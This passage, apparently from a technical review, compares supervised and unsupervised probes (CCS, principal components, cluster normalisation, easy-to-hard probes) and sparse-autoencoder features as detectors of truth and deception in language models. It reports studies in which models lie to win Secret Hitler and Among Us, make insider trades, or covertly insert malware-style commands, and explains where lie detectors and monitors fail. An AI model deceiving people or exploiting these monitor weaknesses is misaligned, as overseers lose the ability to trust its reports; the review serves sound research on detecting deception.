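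Accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for the principal component and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects the model's knowledge should not depend on the prompt's instructions. They also see no principled way to choose a prompt without labels. The differences were less systematic on the two T5 models, and T5-11B's accuracy mostly stayed at chance.

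Laurito and colleagues found the TruthfulQA results too variable to interpret and considered many of the dataset's questions ambiguous. They repeated the test with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Supervised logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |

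The default prompt seems to have made the correct answers less prominent, which matters only to methods that search for prominent patterns. The supervised probe did equally well with every prompt, so the answers were no harder to find with labels. The instructions might also have changed which direction carried the information. The supervised results can't rule this out, because the researchers fitted a new probe for each prompt.

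### Agreement between CCS and principal components

If the consistency requirement mattered, CCS should find something a method without it would miss. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measured how often CCS and the first principal component gave the same answer. Two independent classifiers with accuracies a and b would agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), or 68% of the time if both were 80% accurate. For every model and dataset tested, the two methods agreed more often than this formula predicts.

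The researchers take the result as evidence that the consistency requirement contributes little. This fits the earlier finding that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. But showing that two methods' errors are not independent is weak evidence, because even quite different methods would tend to get the same hard questions wrong. In the tests described in the previous section, Schouten and Bloem also found tokens at which CCS succeeded and the first principal component failed.

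### Objections and replies

One objection is that the distractions are artificial. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a real dataset is unlikely to contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed". The words also came at the end of the text, so the researchers read the activation at the inserted word, where its effect was probably strong. Alice's opinions are closer to ordinary text. The prompt-wording test adds no distraction, but its results are the least consistent across models.

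A prominent feature can also be present without an experimenter adding it. In the electronics shop, it could be whether an answer helps close a sale. The researcher would then have no inserted word to check for, and would need either labels or a guess about the competing feature to notice the problem.

In the stated-opinion experiment, a probe could predict Alice's opinion without representing anyone's beliefs. The prompt contains the word for her opinion and then the appended answer, so the probe could just detect whether the two words match. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation fits their results equally well. The experiment still shows that the probes failed to find sentiment, but it is weak evidence that they can find another person's beliefs. The implied-opinion experiment is better evidence, because the prompt never states Alice's answer to the test question. A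 probe could still succeed there by combining the correct topic with whether the text is about a company.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns accepts that several features behave like truth but is more hopeful because he thinks there are only a few. If so, a researcher could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge, and CCS would only have to narrow down the candidates.

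Farquhar and colleagues doubt that truth is one of only a few consistent features in a model. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, since a person who thinks a claim is true will normally think its negation is false. They therefore expect that adding more consistency requirements would not solve the problem. They offer this as speculation about future methods, and their experiments do not count how many such features a model has.

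Marks points out that if a model encoded every possible combination of N basic properties, the number of directions would grow roughly as 2ᴺ. But his experiments tested only combinations of two, and their lower salience might help a researcher set them aside.

Even with a short list of candidate features, we would still have to choose among them. Labels can eliminate a candidate only if it disagrees with the truth on a question that people can answer. A feature that tracked what well-informed people believe might pass every test that uses labels and fail only where those people are wrong. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the experiments, Varma (2024) suggests looking for a difference in how models represent truth and other features internally, but this is not yet a method.

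### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues used cluster normalisation to try to remove distractions before fitting a probe. The method first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. In the three-entry example above, this gives (0, 1, 0) for a "Banana" question and (0, −1, 0) for a "Shed" question. The appended answer and its combination with the word cancel, leaving only the word. A clustering algorithm then groups the questions by these averages, without any information about what the distraction is.

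The last step is to subtract the averages for the two appended answers within each cluster, instead of over the whole dataset. Every "positive" text in the "Banana" cluster has 1 as its third entry and every "negative" text has −1, so the subtraction removes the combination that CCS had found instead of truth. It leaves truth in the data if each cluster contains both praising and critical reviews. The researchers used the clusters only for training. When testing the probes, they subtracted averages over the whole test set, because new inputs might not belong to any of the old clusters.

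The results for Mistral-7B below give the accuracy in classifying the sentiment of IMDb reviews.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 51% | 68% |
| First principal component with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| Supervised logistic regression | 94% | 85% |

Cluster normalisation repaired most of the damage from the random words. It also helped CCS when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but made almost no difference to the principal component there. The pattern was broadly similar across six models, with smaller gains for Alice's opinion than for random words. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was an exception, as its probes did worse with cluster normalisation when the prompt included Alice's opinion.

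Cluster normalisation works only if the distracting feature divides the pair averages into separate groups. In the prompt-wording experiment, every question in a given version has the same instructions, so there are no such groups. Cluster normalisation therefore changed CCS's accuracy by no more than about one percentage point for any of the three prompts, and it did not change the principal component's accuracy at all. In the electronics shop, it might help if questions where "Yes" favours a sale formed a distinct cluster. A property that varied gradually from one question to the next would be harder to remove.

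Clustering can also fail if it separates the questions too well. If one cluster contained only praising reviews, the subtraction would remove truth along with the distraction, just as ordinary subtraction does when every question has the same correct answer. Laurito and colleagues assume that the pair averages contain no information about the correct answer, which they report seems to hold in practice but may need further study. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold for film reviews, because both halves of a pair contain the same review and so share its sentiment.

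Canavan and colleagues ran tests with more realistic salient features, such as political leaning. They tried cluster normalisation on some of their datasets and found that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions.

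## Supervised and unsupervised probes compared on the same tests

Label-free methods can detect a prominent feature instead of truth, but a supervised probe might fail on the same inputs. In the original CCS experiments, Burns and colleagues trained the supervised probe on labels from the dataset they tested it on. Such labels would not be available for answers that no human can judge. A more realistic comparison for CCS is a probe trained on easier questions, and Canavan and colleagues tested both methods on the same models and questions.

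### The labels each method used

Canavan and colleagues assume that a researcher has unlabelled examples of the task of interest, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a base model without assistant training. All their probes read contrast pairs and score a claim as

w · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)),

so they differ only in how they choose w.

| Probe | Target examples used to fit w | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
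| Random probe | none | target labels, for the sign only |
| CCS | all training examples | target labels, for the sign only |
| First principal component | all training examples | target labels, for the sign only |
| Easy-to-hard probe | none | labels of the easy examples |
| CCS with an added easy-to-hard loss | all training examples | labels of the easy examples |
| Supervised ceiling | all training examples | labels of the target training examples |

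The easy examples are statements that one number is larger than another. Adding other kinds of simple statements made little difference in preliminary tests. The supervised ceiling estimates how well a linear probe could do if target labels were available. The random probe is the same kind of baseline Roger used.

The test setup slightly favours the label-free methods because they get help with the sign and every probe uses the layer where CCS did best.

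The comparison also includes methods that only prompt the model. The simplest uses a question about whether a claim is true and compares the probabilities of the two answers. "Bootstrapped" prompting puts the model's answers into the next prompt as worked examples and repeats this several times.

### Opinions, punctuation and politics

The first tests use Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems. Each prompt contains two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and the claim that the first is more correct. In one version, the prompt also mentions a professor's answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. Other versions change the punctuation or tense of one solution, also chosen at random.

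The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

Accuracy could also drop because a professor's answer, unlike punctuation, would normally be good evidence of which solution is correct. If the opinion changes the model's own estimate of which solution is right, even a probe that tracks this estimate perfectly will lose accuracy. The drop therefore does not show by itself that a probe has picked up the wrong property.

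The tests on political statements separate the two properties more clearly. They use LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another, unrelated label for political leaning. One prompt asks whether a statement is left-wing, and the other asks whether it is factually correct.

When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method agreed more closely with the leaning labels than with the correctness labels, as it should. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, every label-free and easy-to-hard method still agreed more closely with the leaning labels, except for some combinations of principal components described below. The easy-to-hard probe did so even though it was trained on statements labeled only for truth.

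CCS might track political leaning because leaning accounts for more of the variation in the activations. That explanation works less well for the easy-to-hard probe, since it was trained on number comparisons, which have nothing to do with politics. The model may be more likely to treat one side's claims as true, or it may lack the information to tell whether many of the statements are true, and a better probe would not fix either problem.

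A similar test used comments from a news site, some toxic and some sexually explicit. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as or better than the explicitness labels.

### Unbalanced training sets

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set. As calculated earlier, centring should remove truth from the activations when every claim has the same truth value. CCS and the principal component did perform much worse when every training solution was correct, but when every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as with a balanced set.

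Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising. One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. Centring removes only the average, so this variation would remain, and it might lie along the same direction as truth. Correct solutions would vary less in this way.

A more practical test concerns rare attacks. Each example is a sequence of ten commands that a system administrator proposes to run, and the model judges whether the sequence is suspicious. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote most of the commands, either while trying to complete a task honestly or while secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. Safe examples made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

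| Training set | Model | Easy-to-hard probe | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or 100% safe | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | at most 0.75 |
| 99% or 100% safe | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | at most 0.75 |
| 50% safe | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.75 (CCS) |

The easy-to-hard probe's AUROC doesn't depend on the share of attacks in the training examples, because the probe never uses them. It reached 0.87 on the larger model, even though comparing numbers has little in common with spotting malware. But on the smaller model, CCS did better than this probe when half the training examples were attacks. Labels on an easy task therefore don't always beat unlabelled examples of the real one, although a researcher looking for rare attacks is unlikely to have a set that is half attacks.

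The data may also contain a shortcut. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could get some of its score from recognising that model's commands. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise the same work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and attribute the weak label-free results on balanced data to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would gain little.

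### Questions without a right answer

A probe should give confident scores only where the model can determine the answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-70B with a mix of GSM8K solutions and political opinions, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should score high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in between.

AUROC on the mathematics problems cannot reveal whether a probe does this, because it ignores the scores of the opinions. They therefore added a measure of relative confidence. Let G be the scores on GSM8K and P the scores on political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P. The measure is

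½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets of scores. Some made-up values show how the measure behaves.

| Var(G) | Var(P) | μ_G − μ_P | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 10% |

In the first row, every opinion gets the same mid-range score, which is the ideal result. In the third row, the probe's confidence is as high for opinions as for mathematics. In the last row, the probe mostly separates mathematics from politics.

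Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the averages are equal, 60% means the mathematics scores have only 1.5 times the variance of the political scores.

The methods failed for different reasons. CCS separated the examples by source dataset, while bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic and makes the datasets unusually easy to tell apart, so the CCS result may not carry over to a more uniform set of questions. But bootstrapped prompting could treat opinions as facts in any set that contains opinions.

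### Combining the two kinds of method

Canavan and colleagues tried several ways of combining easy labels with a label-free method, since the labels might help the method distinguish truth from other prominent patterns.

The simplest combined method adds the CCS loss on the unlabelled target examples to the ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. CCS should then favour a direction that also classifies the easy examples correctly.

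The others are ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. One version needs no labels to set the weights. It adds the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples. Another version weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy examples, in proportion to

exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1].

A component with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons thus gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

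Only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning on LIAR, and they did not do so on the news comments. No combination reached 60% relative confidence on the mixture of mathematics and politics, and none passed 0.75 on the malicious commands when nearly all the training examples were safe. On the malicious commands test, the plain easy-to-hard probe on the 70B model outperformed every method that combined easy labels with target examples.

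The gain on LIAR suggests that a weaker component carried information about factual correctness. But a researcher without target labels would not know when to look beyond the strongest component, because they could not tell whether an ensemble was helping, as it did on LIAR, or not, as on the news comments.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

In an earlier comparison, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model should accept 20 + 30 = 60 when the prompt contains his name.

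The researchers fitted supervised probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Between training and testing, the questions get harder and the model's output changes from truthful to untruthful. The training labels match both the truth and the model's output, as in Jayabahu's ally trials.

The researchers fitted CCS and the principal component on the same easy questions, using labels only to choose the sign. In a second version, they fitted both on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, and chose the sign using correct answers.

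Mallen and colleagues report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

(AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

The lower figure comes from probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the upper one from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The results below are averages over models and datasets.

| Method | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
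|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | not tested |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 0.72 | not tested |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| First principal component | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The best supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on questions that the model was trained to answer wrongly and that were harder than any in the probe's training set. When the researchers changed only the name and not the difficulty, this probe recovered 89% of the gap, and the two label-free methods each recovered 66%.

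Both label-free methods did worse when fitted directly on the questions of interest, even with correct answers used to fix the sign, as the right-hand column shows. This weakens a central argument for such methods, that a researcher can fit them on those questions. Mixing Alice's and Bob's prompts may have introduced prominent differences unrelated to truth, as the inserted words did in the previous section.

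Variation in wording can have a similar effect. Mallen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B with at least ten templates per dataset, then with varied text that always ended in "Is the statement factually correct?"

| Method | One template | Varied templates | Varied text, fixed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
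| First principal component | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| First principal component, fitted on all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

When the templates varied, CCS and the principal component lost almost all their predictive power, while the supervised probe barely changed. With the fixed closing question, the principal component fitted on all questions did about as well as logistic regression, although the supervised difference of means still reached 0.78. Adding such a question is an easy precaution because it doesn't require knowing the answers. But label-free results can depend heavily on the template, which is less encouraging.

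The one clear advantage of label-free probes was that their performance on Bob's hard questions was easier to predict. If CCS or the principal component worked on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's too. At later layers, supervised probes sometimes followed the model's false output instead of the truth, even though they had scored well on Alice's questions. CCS and the principal component rarely did this, but they often worked poorly on Alice's questions.

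The supervised results therefore depend on choosing a good layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which the probe's AUROC minus 0.5, measured on the source questions, was at least 95% of the maximum across layers. This rule uses only source labels and tends to select the middle layers, where supervised probes transferred best.

The probes can also help flag unreliable answers without deciding which answer is right. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and measured how unusual new outputs were by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 for supervised probes, 0.90 for CCS and 0.91 for the principal component. The detector did worse on the datasets where the model had not properly learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it was responding to a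 difference in how the model produced its answers, and not only to Bob's name.

Errors that a model was fine-tuned to make are only partly like deception. A model that has learned to imitate Bob does not give false answers to achieve a goal, and the truth may be easier to detect in its activations than in those of a model trained to hide it.

### GENIES

Another comparison from the same year shows how a label-free probe can appear to transfer when it has learned very little. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-30B could learn to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. This task is broader than honesty, although some of the tests concern common falsehoods or agreement with a user's mistaken views. They built 69 distribution shifts and selected 15 difficult ones as a benchmark.

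The supervised methods used labelled source examples, while CCS used source examples without labels. The rules let each method see only one target example at a time when making predictions, so no method could look for patterns across the target set. This removed the main advantage CCS is supposed to have.

Scores are relative to a baseline that always picks the response the model finds more probable. If S is a method's accuracy on the target, Z the baseline's accuracy, and T the accuracy the model can reach after training on target examples, the score is

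(S − Z) / T.

| Method | Average score on the 15 shifts | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 12% | 86% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 9% | 85% |
| CCS | 4% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning the model (LoRA) | 4% | 94% |
| Random direction | −1% | 50% |

A method that matched the model's full ability on every shift would score about 48%, so the best method recovered only a quarter of what was possible. Fine-tuning was the most accurate method without a shift but did no better than CCS under a shift.

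The tie flatters CCS, which was barely above chance on data like its own training examples. Its largest gains came where the baseline was worse than guessing. In one test, the instruction asks for a wrong answer, and the baseline chooses correctly only 18% of the time. With T at 95%, tossing a coin would score

(0.50 − 0.18) / 0.95 ≈ 0.34.

CCS scored 0.38 on this test and random directions scored 0.36, while fine-tuning and the difference of means both scored slightly below zero. CCS scored higher than those two because its outputs favored correct answers less to begin with, not because it captured the unusual instruction any better.

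The results are less clear on the tests closest to honesty. On TruthfulQA, CCS and fine-tuning both scored 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the difference of means and 0.11 for random directions. On a test of whether the model prefers responses that repeat a user's mistake, the difference of means scored 0.23, CCS 0.11 and fine-tuning −0.10. CCS beat random directions on both tests, but it did so poorly on its own training task that it's hard to know what it had learned.

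### Negated statements

Researchers disagree about why probes often fail on negated statements. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that probes fail to generalise across negation and blamed the probing techniques. Bürger and colleagues traced such failures to a two-dimensional truth subspace. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements mixes the subspace's general direction t_G with its polarity-sensitive direction t_P.

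*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether the failure depends more on the probe or on the model. The researchers fitted four kinds of supervised probe, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on affirmative statements about a topic, then applied them to negated versions of the same facts.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
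| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The number of successes rises with the model's general ability, and the choice of probe made little difference except on the weakest models. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the models, not the probes, caused the earlier failures. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, t_G would be longer than t_P in the more capable models, so a probe that mixes the two would still mostly rank true negated statements above false ones.

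The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. An AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success, so "six out of six" does not mean the probes were reliable. The researchers also chose each model's layer using labelled statements that included negated ones, which gave the probes some help from the target data. The larger models differ from the smaller ones in training as well as size, so it is unclear which matters.

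On Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on affirmative and negated statements together also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", by the same loose standard. They did less well with "or" on three of the six topics.

All of these probes were supervised. Bürger and colleagues' equation also predicts how a label-free method would behave if each contrast pair consisted of a statement and its negation. Let τ be 1 if the affirmative statement is true and −1 if it is false. Leaving out the topic average, the two activations are

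affirmative: τt_G + τt_P

negated: −τt_G + τt_P.

The difference between the activations of a statement and its negation is 2τt_G, because t_P cancels. The first principal component of these differences would therefore point along t_G, even without labels. CCS would also favour t_G, because the two statements get opposite scores only along a direction that ignores t_P. In principle, label-free methods could succeed where a supervised probe fitted only on affirmative statements fails.

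But this calculation assumes that nothing else distinguishes the two halves of a pair. Real activations contain other properties that can also give the two halves opposite scores, and either method would have little to find in a model with a very short t_G. The contrast pairs in the experiments above differ in an appended answer instead of the word "not", so those experiments do not test this prediction.

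### The results side by side

The studies use different measures, so the figures below can be compared only within a row. Where the table gives a single supervised figure for Mallen and colleagues or for Clymer and colleagues, it is the result of the best supervised method on that test.

| Study | Shift | Supervised result | Unsupervised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canavan and colleagues | Number comparisons to political facts | Follows political leaning | Follows political leaning, except some ensembles |
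| Canavan and colleagues | Detecting malicious commands, 99% or 100% safe training set, 70B model | AUROC 0.87 | AUROC at most 0.75 |
| Canavan and colleagues | Detecting malicious commands, balanced training set, 8B model | AUROC 0.67 | AUROC 0.75 (CCS) |
| Canavan and colleagues | Mathematics mixed with political opinions | Relative confidence below 60% | Relative confidence below 60% |
| Mallen and colleagues | Easy questions answered truthfully to hard ones answered falsely | 0.75 of the gap | 0.54 (CCS and principal component) |
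| Mallen and colleagues | The same, with varied templates, Mistral-7B | 0.83 of the gap | −0.01 (CCS), 0.06 (principal component) |
| Clymer and colleagues | 15 difficult shifts in following instructions | 12% | 4% (CCS) |
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Affirmative to negated statements | 0 to 6 of 6 topics, depending on the model | not tested |

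## Sparse-autoencoder features as deception signals

A supervised probe or CCS produces one direction for one purpose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns tens of thousands of directions from ordinary text, and researchers then search them for one that tracks deception. If such a direction existed and were accurately described, researchers could find it without collecting examples of lies.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

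An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation a into a longer list of numbers c, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the usual form, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out,

c = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc) and â = W_dec c + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of c is the value of one SAE feature. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

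‖a − â‖² + λ Σ cᵢ,

averaged over many activations. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises features for being active, so most entries of c are zero for any given token, which makes c a sparse code.

Suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their encoder weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and all biases are zero. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder's raw scores are −1, −2 and 5, so the code is (0, 0, 5). The decoder multiplies 5 by (0.6, 0.8) and recovers (3, 4) exactly. Other codes also recover (3, 4) exactly, but they have a higher loss at λ = 0.1.

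| Code | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

At λ = 10, the four losses would be 50, 70, 41 and 25, and the best code would be all zeros. An SAE can therefore leave out a property if encoding it would increase the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. This could happen to deception if it affects the activations only slightly or is rare in the SAE's training text.

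Another way to make a code sparse is to keep only the k largest values and set the rest to zero, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) does when evaluating an SAE.

In a standard SAE, a single feature is much like a linear probe with its negative scores set to zero, but its direction is learned by reconstructing activations rather than from honesty labels.

### How features get their labels

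The company Goodfire offers an SAE for an 8B Llama model. The SAE has about 65,000 features, far too many for people to describe by hand, so developers automate the labeling. They run the language model on a large collection of text, record the passages where each feature has its highest values, and ask another language model what those passages have in common. Its short answer becomes the feature's label.

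Labelling a feature "deception" means that the passages where it activated most strongly seemed to be about deception. To work as a lie detector, the feature would also have to activate when the model lies and stay inactive when it does not, and the labelling procedure does not test for either.

Text about deception often looks quite different from a deceptive reply. If the assistant in the electronics shop falsely answers, "Yes, the warranty covers water damage," a feature for discussions of fraud might well stay inactive, because the reply doesn't mention deceit. The same feature could activate strongly if the assistant honestly explained how to recognise a fake repair service.

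### Three uses of the features

Researchers use SAE features as deception signals in three ways, which differ in the labelled data they require.

| Use | What the researcher does | Honesty labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a label | Searches the automatic labels for words such as "deception" | None |
| Choosing by score | Keeps the features that best separate honest from deceptive examples | Labels for the source examples |
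| Inspecting all features together | Compares or plots the complete codes of many replies | Labels to identify which group is deceptive |

When nobody can label the lies, trusting a feature's automatic label is the most attractive option, but it works only if that label is right. A plot of complete sparse-autoencoder codes might show two clusters without labeled examples, but, as with CCS, the clusters could reflect some other prominent feature.

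Choosing a feature by score avoids relying on its automatic label, but the feature, like a supervised probe, may track a cue specific to the source examples. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found this problem with features that distinguished reasoning from other text. Inserting a few tokens associated with these features into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They argue that the sparsity penalty can favour a simple, stable cue over the varied forms a behaviour takes. They did not study deception, but staged lies often come with stable cues too, such as the wording of an instruction.

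Researchers can also train a probe on several features at once, but in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) such probes usually did no better than probes trained on the original activations.

### Labelled features during lies in a game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies to win. It adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The prompt gives the model the leader's role and an invented record of the game so far. Other players then demand to know which side the model is on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying, but the newly elected president can pardon it. All 38 models lied at least once in the main version.

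The researchers examined Gemma 2's activations using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They searched its feature labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found were labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

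We would expect this if the labels describe text about deception. One of Gemma 2's lies began, "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal." By itself, that is an ordinary political statement, and it is false only because of the role the prompt assigned earlier.

The secrecy feature is not clearly a success either. The prompt describes secret loyalties and hidden roles, so the feature might activate for every player, including honest ones. Comparing lies with honest speeches in the same game would settle this, but DeLeeuw and colleagues leave additional control conditions to future work.

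The evidence against the labelled features is also weak. The researchers give no detection rates, only descriptions such as "rarely" and "reliably". In their appendix, they describe two of the supposedly inactive features as "consistently flagged", which may refer to the keyword search or contradict the main result. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. They acknowledge that the lies were not spontaneous, since the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win.

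Adjusting such features did not reliably stop lies in this game or in *Among Us*, discussed below. However, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that similar features did affect a model's truthfulness.

### All features together in the insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more positive result when they inspected all the features together. They wrote 149 prompts by recombining text from an existing insider-trading scenario and gave them to a 70B Llama model. They used simple rules to sort the responses into engagement (the model makes the trade), helpfulness (it finds the trade but does not make it) and refusal (everything else). Most responses were refusals.

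The researchers plotted the SAE codes with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in two dimensions. Engagement and refusal formed separate clusters, both with Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model and with its SAE for the 70B model. They then averaged each feature over the two groups and ranked the features by the size of the difference. On the 8B model, the top features had these labels:

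- quantity fields in structured data
- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns

DeLeeuw and colleagues consider these features relevant to ethical decisions about trading. But a response that makes a trade probably contains an order and a quantity, while a refusal is more likely to discuss the rules. Features for orders, quantities or rules would separate the two groups of responses even if the model had no representation of deception.

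The test groups responses by whether the model engaged or refused, not by whether it lied. A model that openly made an illegal trade would count as engaging, while one that declined and lied about its reasons would count as refusing. The test therefore measures whether SAE features can distinguish these two actions, and it provides little evidence about whether they can detect a false account of them.

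It is also unclear how well the features would classify new responses. A t-SNE plot does not provide an error rate, and some of the 65,000 features will differ between two small groups by chance.

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automatic labels fail to detect deception while unlabelled activations carry a useful signal. They describe their findings as preliminary. Their two tests cannot establish that contrast, because the tests differed in scenarios, models, SAEs and how the features were read. Applying both approaches to the same lies and honest replies would be a fairer comparison.

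### Features chosen by score in *Among Us*

Another game study reached a more favourable conclusion. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play *Among Us*, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being caught. The crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote the impostors out. Each player's prompt includes the rules and the player's role, but no examples of how to deceive.

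The researchers took TruthfulQA questions and answers and added an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. Using Goodfire's SAE for Llama-3.3-70B, they picked the features whose activations differed most between the two instructions, rather than just searching for a promising label. They then tested how well each feature distinguished impostors from crewmates in the game.

| Automatic label, abridged | AUROC |
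|---|---|
| The assistant should promote honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it cannot deceive | 0.526 |
| Four labels about honesty, humility or factual information | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

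All ten features passed the same selection on source data, but only two scored above 0.7 in the game, which was very unlike the questions used to select them. Those two transferred well, but a researcher without labels from the game would not have known to choose them.

The features' automatic labels would not have helped much. "Acts of deception" and "contexts involving deception" mean almost the same thing, yet the two features ranked the players in opposite orders. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the "contexts" feature may respond to text that analyses deception, which crewmates might produce when they discuss whom to vote out. With its sign reversed, this feature would score 0.818, nearly as high as the second-best feature, but knowing to reverse it also requires labelled data.

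The features behind the four scores of exactly 0.500 may have been inactive throughout the game. If a feature is zero for every example, every comparison between an impostor and a crewmate is a tie, and the AUROC is exactly one half.

### Linear probes in the same game

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic probes on a different model, Microsoft's Phi-4. The probes used activations from the last ten tokens at layer 20 of 40. A probe trained on RepEng, an existing set of contrasting examples, had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying in the game and 0.99 for deception. They report that probes trained on instructions to pretend to be dishonest consistently exceeded 0.95, even when applied only to the deceptive statement and not to the reasoning before it.

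These probes did not transfer to TruthfulQA answers presented without an instruction. The researchers suggest this is because the probes detect intended dishonesty, and a model reading a wrong answer in that setting is not trying to deceive anyone.

The probe results show that a high score in this game does not require an SAE. The two methods were applied to different models, so we cannot conclude from these results whether SAE features are better or worse than ordinary probes.

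### An impostor's role and an impostor's lies

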